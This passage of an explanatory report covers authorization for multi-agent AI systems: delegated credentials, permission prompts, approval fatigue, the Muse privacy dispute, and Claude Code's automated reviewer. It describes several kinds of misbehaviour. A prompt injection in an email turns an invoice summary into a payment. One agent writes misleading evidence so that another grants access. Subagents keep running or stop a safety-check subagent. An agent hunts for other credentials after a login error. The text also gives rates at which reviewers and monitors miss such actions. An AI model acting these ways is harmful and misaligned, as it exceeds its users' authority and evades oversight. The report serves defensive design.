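s₀ = H(K, identifier)

s₁ = H(s₀, "chunks 100 to 500")

s₂ = H(s₁, "read only").

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and the latest signature, but none of the earlier ones. To add a caveat, the holder signs it using the latest signature as the key. A subagent that receives the macaroon with s₂ can add a caveat limiting it to chunk 235. To remove "read only", it would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. The service knows K, so it can recompute the whole chain and detect a missing or altered caveat. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat, so adding a looser one,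 such as "chunks 1 to 1,000", doesn't expand the holder's access.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that the user is still logged in.

| | Token exchange | Macaroon |
|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow it | The authorization server | Anyone who holds it |
| Contact needed to narrow it | A request to the server each time | None |
| Who can verify it | Usually any service that trusts the server | Only the service that issued it |
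| Record of who acts for whom | The token can include one | None unless somebody adds it |

A macaroon works for anyone who has a copy, so the parent must keep the broader original away from the subagent. That is difficult if both agents run in one process or can read the same files. The service must also be able to check each caveat, which is possible for "read only" but not for "only for writing a summary".

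### How an invoice summary becomes a payment

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an invented example of a limit that disappears between two agents:

1. A user authorises an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among others, to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message containing text from an outsider.
3. The text asks for a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent but doesn't pass on the read-only limit.
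5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service can verify the caller, but it has no record that the request began with a line in somebody's email.

The limit disappears at step 4. If the orchestrator passed on a read-only credential there, the finance agent might still attempt the payment, but the service would refuse it at step 5. It is safer to narrow the credential at step 1, before the orchestrator reads any outside text, because an orchestrator that follows the attacker's instructions at step 3 can't be relied on to add a restriction at step 4. If its own credential is already narrowed, it can't pass on the permissions that were removed.

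A narrowed credential doesn't help if the finance agent has its own permission to make payments and the payment service accepts that alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe this as a confused deputy among agents. They point out that models generally aren't trained to question the authority of whoever sends them instructions. They recommend checking authorisation again at every privileged action. For the invoices, the check would have to combine the user's limit with the finance agent's permissions:

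{read invoices} ∩ {read invoices, make payments} = {read invoices}.

Long delegation chains make an agent more likely to carry out a request the user never intended. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that agents may pass along any request that doesn't clearly break a rule. It proposes that agents challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person. This could catch some mistakes that a credential allows, but unlike the payment service's check, it relies on a model that has read the attacker's text.

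A read-only credential doesn't make the summary trustworthy. If the outsider's message gives false bank details for a real supplier, the agent may repeat them in the summary, and the user may pay the wrong account by hand.

Current products often leave developers to narrow permissions themselves. According to the same review, the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 authorization rules cover the connection between a client and a server, but provide no way to narrow permissions for the next agent in a chain. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for running agents, one agent calls another using the permissions of a fixed role rather than a narrower set of the permissions the user delegated.

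### Separate rights that add up

Even when each agent passes on only some of its permissions, the permissions of subagents working in parallel can add up. If one subagent has the set of rights A₁, another has A₂, and they can exchange information, an attacker who influences both may be able to use every right in either set (A₁ ∪ A₂).

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* proposes a way to find such combinations before a company deploys its agents. The method draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if U can write something that V reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It keeps the arrow only if a score for the potential influence reaches a threshold set by the company. The score is higher when the agents' actions involve distant parts of the company or sensitive resources. The reach of U, written E(U), is then

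E(U) = A(U) ∪ the rights of every agent that U can reach by following arrows.

In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an agent requests access to a restricted release and writes the evidence for the review. A second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to grant access. The first agent can't approve its own request, but it can write misleading evidence to get the second agent to approve it. The permissions to write evidence and to grant access look harmless when listed separately.

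The method finds combinations that could be dangerous, but according to the paper, a path in the graph isn't evidence that agents have actually executed it. If most of a company's agents can message one another, a low threshold will probably also flag many harmless pairs.

Agents can also combine information that each of them is allowed to read. An assistant with access to a calendar, location data, email and contacts may infer a relationship that isn't recorded in any of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compared ten kinds of protection and found none that limits the total information an agent gathers to what its task requires. Tracking where data came from helps somewhat, but a program that checks one request at a time can't detect when information is being combined this way.

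### Subagents that keep running

When a user stops an orchestrator, its subagents may keep running unsupervised. On Unix, ending a process doesn't automatically end its child processes. If the subagents share the orchestrator's process, ending that process stops them all, but cancelling only the orchestrator's conversation may not.

Reid and colleagues recommend that when an orchestrator shuts down, it should tell its subagents to shut down too. An orchestrator that crashes may be unable to do this, so they also recommend limits on how long subagents can run, how many can run, and what resources they can use. They don't test these measures.

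Permission to stop other agents needs limits too. Cai and colleagues showed that one OpenClaw subagent could follow an instruction to stop another subagent of the same parent. The stopped subagent might have been doing a safety check. They also found that subagents kept working from the information they had received at the start, so a running subagent could continue with an old instruction after the user had corrected the orchestrator. The researchers propose a shared log of withdrawn information that each subagent would check before acting.

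Somebody also has to cancel the subagent's credentials. Under the token exchange standard, cancelling the developer's original token doesn't automatically cancel the reviewer's new one. Unless the operator has built a way to pass on the cancellation, the new token keeps working until it expires. A service that uses macaroons can cancel an original and all its narrowed copies together by deleting their shared secret key.

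Cancelling everything that descends from one agent can also cancel too much. Suppose a reporting agent gets its authority from both a sales agent and a finance agent. If the company withdraws only the sales agent's delegation, the reporting agent should keep working for finance. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing single delegations in this way and includes a prototype. If the company withdraws both delegations at once, the reporting agent has to stop. A program that calculated the effect of each withdrawal separately would miss this, because neither withdrawal alone stops the agent.

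Withdrawing a permission is harder when work is already under way. A subagent may have sent a payment request that another system is about to complete. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) argues that stopping every descendant agent can miss such a request, because the request has already left the group. The paper proposes a protocol to confirm that no remaining agent, message or pending action can use the withdrawn permission. To do this, the protocol must account for every place the permission went, including the payment system.

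## What users can decide at a permission prompt

Giving an agent fewer permissions leaves less to revoke later, but it also leaves people with more requests to decide. Narrow grants help only if people decide those requests well. For example, when the agent fixing the test needs the neighbouring folder, the developer has to decide whether to allow access, which a broader grant would have made unnecessary.

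### Three kinds of question

| What the prompt asks | Example | What the user needs to know | How long the answer lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to trust an app | May Terminal read the Documents folder? | What will run in Terminal, now and later | Until the user withdraws it |
| Whether to allow one action | May the agent run this command? | What the command will do, and whether the task needs it | Usually for that action only |
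| Which resources a task may use | May this task use the project folder and the package registry? | Which files and sites the work will involve | Until the task ends |

The question about the app appears least often, but when the app is a terminal, nobody can answer it properly, because the answer also applies to programs the user hasn't installed yet.

Coding agents usually ask the user to approve a single action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that their prompts show the command but not its effect on the user's files. The command's text rarely reveals what the program will do. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 reports the paper examined. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission.

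A permission prompt that asks about resources, such as folders and sites, uses terms the developer knows. But at the start of a job, the developer may not know which folders the agent will need, because the fault could turn out to be in a neighboring library. When an application needs only one file, the user can grant access by picking it in an Open dialog, but an agent may need hundreds.

### Android's installation screen

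Researchers studied these problems long before AI agents. In 2012, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and users could cancel if they disliked the list. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users online and observed others in a laboratory. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

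In the laboratory study, 17% of participants looked at the permissions while installing an app, and 42% didn't know permissions existed, according to slides by Egelman (2012), one of the researchers. In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they looked.

Those users had to accept or reject an app before seeing it do anything. A developer can refuse a single request from an agent and usually knows what the agent is working on, so developers might make better decisions.

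### How often developers approve requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% the company had reported earlier. The high rate alone doesn't prove that developers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every request if the agent rarely asked to do anything harmful.

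Other figures from the same source are harder to explain that way. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Many had also written rules that let the agent run any Python or Node program without asking, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

When Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections were probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety. Still, developers seem to engage more with a description of the whole job than with individual commands. This is a modest argument for asking users to approve access to resources when the agent presents its plan.

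Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who checked and approved requests by hand, called it exhausting.

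Nearly all of the same people were more willing to grant read-only access, and 81% were more willing when the access had clear limits. Two thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task, and 56% said they would never grant administrator access. Most of them seem to know roughly which requests are dangerous, but applying that knowledge to every prompt, all day, is harder.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Reviewing the code afterwards may not reveal that a command deleted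 data or read a password, because the command may leave no trace in the code.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. People who follow security news may simply be more candid about their habits, but the result gives little support to the idea that warnings alone will make developers careful.

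Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and neither sample represents developers in general.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic has also run a controlled test, hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though no such command ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the prompt.

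The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is fairly direct evidence of approval fatigue with agents. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others in some other way.

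The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer with a production database. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. The true rate for developers at work may well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher for prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

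### Rules that users set in advance

Users could avoid most prompts by deciding once for a whole category of actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

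One group of users approved or refused each action. In another group, a model allowed some actions and users decided on the rest. The last group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the user saw a prompt |
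|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| A model first, then the user | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan counted the time they spent writing rules and found that they didn't reliably save time overall. They felt about as much in control as everyone else.

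In the group with the model, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and users still approved nearly half of them. The prompts described each action without recommending whether to approve it. A reviewer that spots a problem but leaves the decision to the user may therefore be less effective than one that blocks the action.

Not all these approvals were mistakes. Over 80% of people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call many travellers would welcome. The study put no real money or data at stake. It also can't explain why the rule-writers approved more, because they saw prompts only for the categories they had marked "ask".

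Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated approvals. If a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, it could offer a rule that allows messages to that colleague only. Salerno et al. are warier, because someone who approves the same request 20 times may just be tired. Asking the user to confirm the proposed rule would help, but it adds another prompt.

### The Muse dispute

In September 2026, Meta released its agent Muse for the Mac, where it can work with a user's files, messages, calendar, notes and mail. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, then posted screenshots in which Muse asked about a conversation in Apple's Messages app. Aten said Muse had no permission to see the conversation. According to a news report quoted in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026), when Aten asked Muse how it knew about the conversation, it replied that it had seen notification previews and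 not the message history, but it had no good answer about how it had received the previews.

According to Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026), Aten accused Muse of reading private messages while Full Disk Access was off. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone denied that this was possible, writing that Muse could read messages only if the user had turned on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector.

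Reece (2026), the developer of Micro.blog, describes in *Muse privacy and trust* how he added test code to the app to open the Messages database. Like Muse, Micro.blog runs outside Apple's sandbox, but macOS blocked the attempt because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. Reece then tried to reach the database by controlling Terminal, which did have that access. macOS displayed a request for permission to control Terminal. Reece thinks Aten would have noticed such a request.

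These tests support Meta's account of how macOS works, but they ran on Reece's Mac and can't show which settings were on when Aten used Muse. Aten may have turned on Full Disk Access without realising what it allowed, or Muse may have learned of the conversation by a route that Reece didn't test. Muse gave its own explanation, but Reece believes the model made it up. Reece is fairly confident that Muse doesn't read messages without permission, but concedes that it is "really hard to go back in time" and find out what went wrong.

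A dated record of the permissions Aten granted and the files Muse opened might have settled the dispute, but Mac users had no way to see what an app had done with Full Disk Access. The public argument was therefore based on Aten's recollection and the company's conflicting description of its product.

### The argument over the macOS dialogs

After this dispute, Apple introduced new Full Disk Access dialogs in macOS 27.3 that ask users to choose folders or confirm each kind of data an app could reach. John Gruber, a writer on Apple quoted by Tsai, had feared that Apple would go too far, but found that the changes added clarity and gave users more control. Viticci expects that most people will better understand what they are granting, and that experienced users will happily click through the warnings to give Codex or Claude access to the whole disk.

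The sceptics are mainly worried about the choice of folders. Kevin Grant, a developer whom Tsai also quotes, questions whether users understand the consequences of allowing some folders and refusing others. He wants the app to work out which combination it needs and present that to the user. Apple's instructions tell users who aren't sure which folders to choose to contact the app's developer. That advice is reasonable for a mail filter, but the developer of a general-purpose agent can't know which folders to recommend, because that depends on what the user asks the agent to do.

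Both sides have a point, since they are mostly discussing different questions. The warning about the whole disk gives people accurate information that many probably didn't have. Choosing folders takes knowledge that the dialog doesn't supply. Neither side cites a test with users. One advantage of the dialogs over a coding agent's prompts is that people see them only when they add an app, so they have less chance to develop a habit of clicking through.

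A correct choice may also fail to take effect. Tsai still hears from customers whose apps don't appear in the list after they add them, and some have had to reset every app's permissions to fix it.

### A model as the reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without review.
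2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewing model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read.
3. A quick check blocks anything doubtful. If it objects, the model reasons through the case more slowly and makes the final decision.
4. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

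A separate check scans what the agent reads for prompt injections and adds a warning if it finds one. The reviewing model never sees a malicious note in a package, so the note can't influence it directly. But the reviewing model also can't determine whether the agent looked up or guessed the name of a file or job it is trying to delete.

Under the default rules, the reviewer is supposed to stop an agent that responds to a login error by searching for other credentials, which is close to what an agent did at PocketOS.

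In an early test on 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also let through 17% of real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, though this is a rough estimate based on only 52 cases. In most of these misses, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up a set of changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

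In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so having a person check every command as well would have added little, at least with reviewers like these.

The company's prompt injection tests show little about how much its reviewer helps, because its newest models resisted almost every attack without it. In these tests, which the company commissioned from an outside firm, none of 720 attacks worked on those models in auto mode, but the average success rate with no reviewer was only 0.09%. OpenAI's Codex gives a better indication of how much review can help. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with its automated reviewer, though the two modes may differ in other ways.

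Outside evidence is more mixed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first independent evaluation and used deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to Yan, it found that automated review missed some actions that went too far. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that a security researcher's later attacks succeeded in 60% to 80% of a handful of runs. The programmer Willison (2026) would like to believe Anthropic's results but wants more independent confirmation.

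Automated review can also leave users unsure who approved an action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents often made users choose between constant prompts and a reviewing model they could barely inspect or control. Michael and Roesner selected "Needs approval" for a tool in the Claude chatbot, but Claude still created an email draft without asking. By contrast, Codex had a visible setting for automated review, which was off by default.

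### Defaults and administrators' policy

Claude Code's original settings, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls a "safe default", required approval for every file change and shell command. Many users turned these checks off to avoid the prompts. Apple met similar resistance when a test version of macOS Sequoia asked people every week whether an app could keep recording the screen. After complaints, Apple reduced the frequency to once a month, as MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* reports.

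A default works better if people can leave it on. A sandbox can help by allowing ordinary work without prompts. If the user can undo an action, Yan suggests letting it proceed after a short countdown unless the user cancels. Defaults matter most to people who won't change them, and Pirch and colleagues found that securely running the agents they tested took detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration.

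Users also need to be able to change their minds. Michael and Roesner found no way within the Claude Cowork app to revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but an old session still had it when the user returned to that session. Only 6 of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

In companies, administrators can make some of these decisions for everyone. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* notes that auto mode needed an administrator's approval when it first appeared. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that auto mode has since become the default on every plan, and that a project's own settings files can't turn it on. Administrators can choose a different mode for their staff or switch auto mode off. They can also prohibit specific actions, which the reviewing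 model must then block even if an employee asks for them.

An administrator knows which servers and data the company must not lose and can list them once, without time pressure, but doesn't know which folder a failing test needs access to. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.
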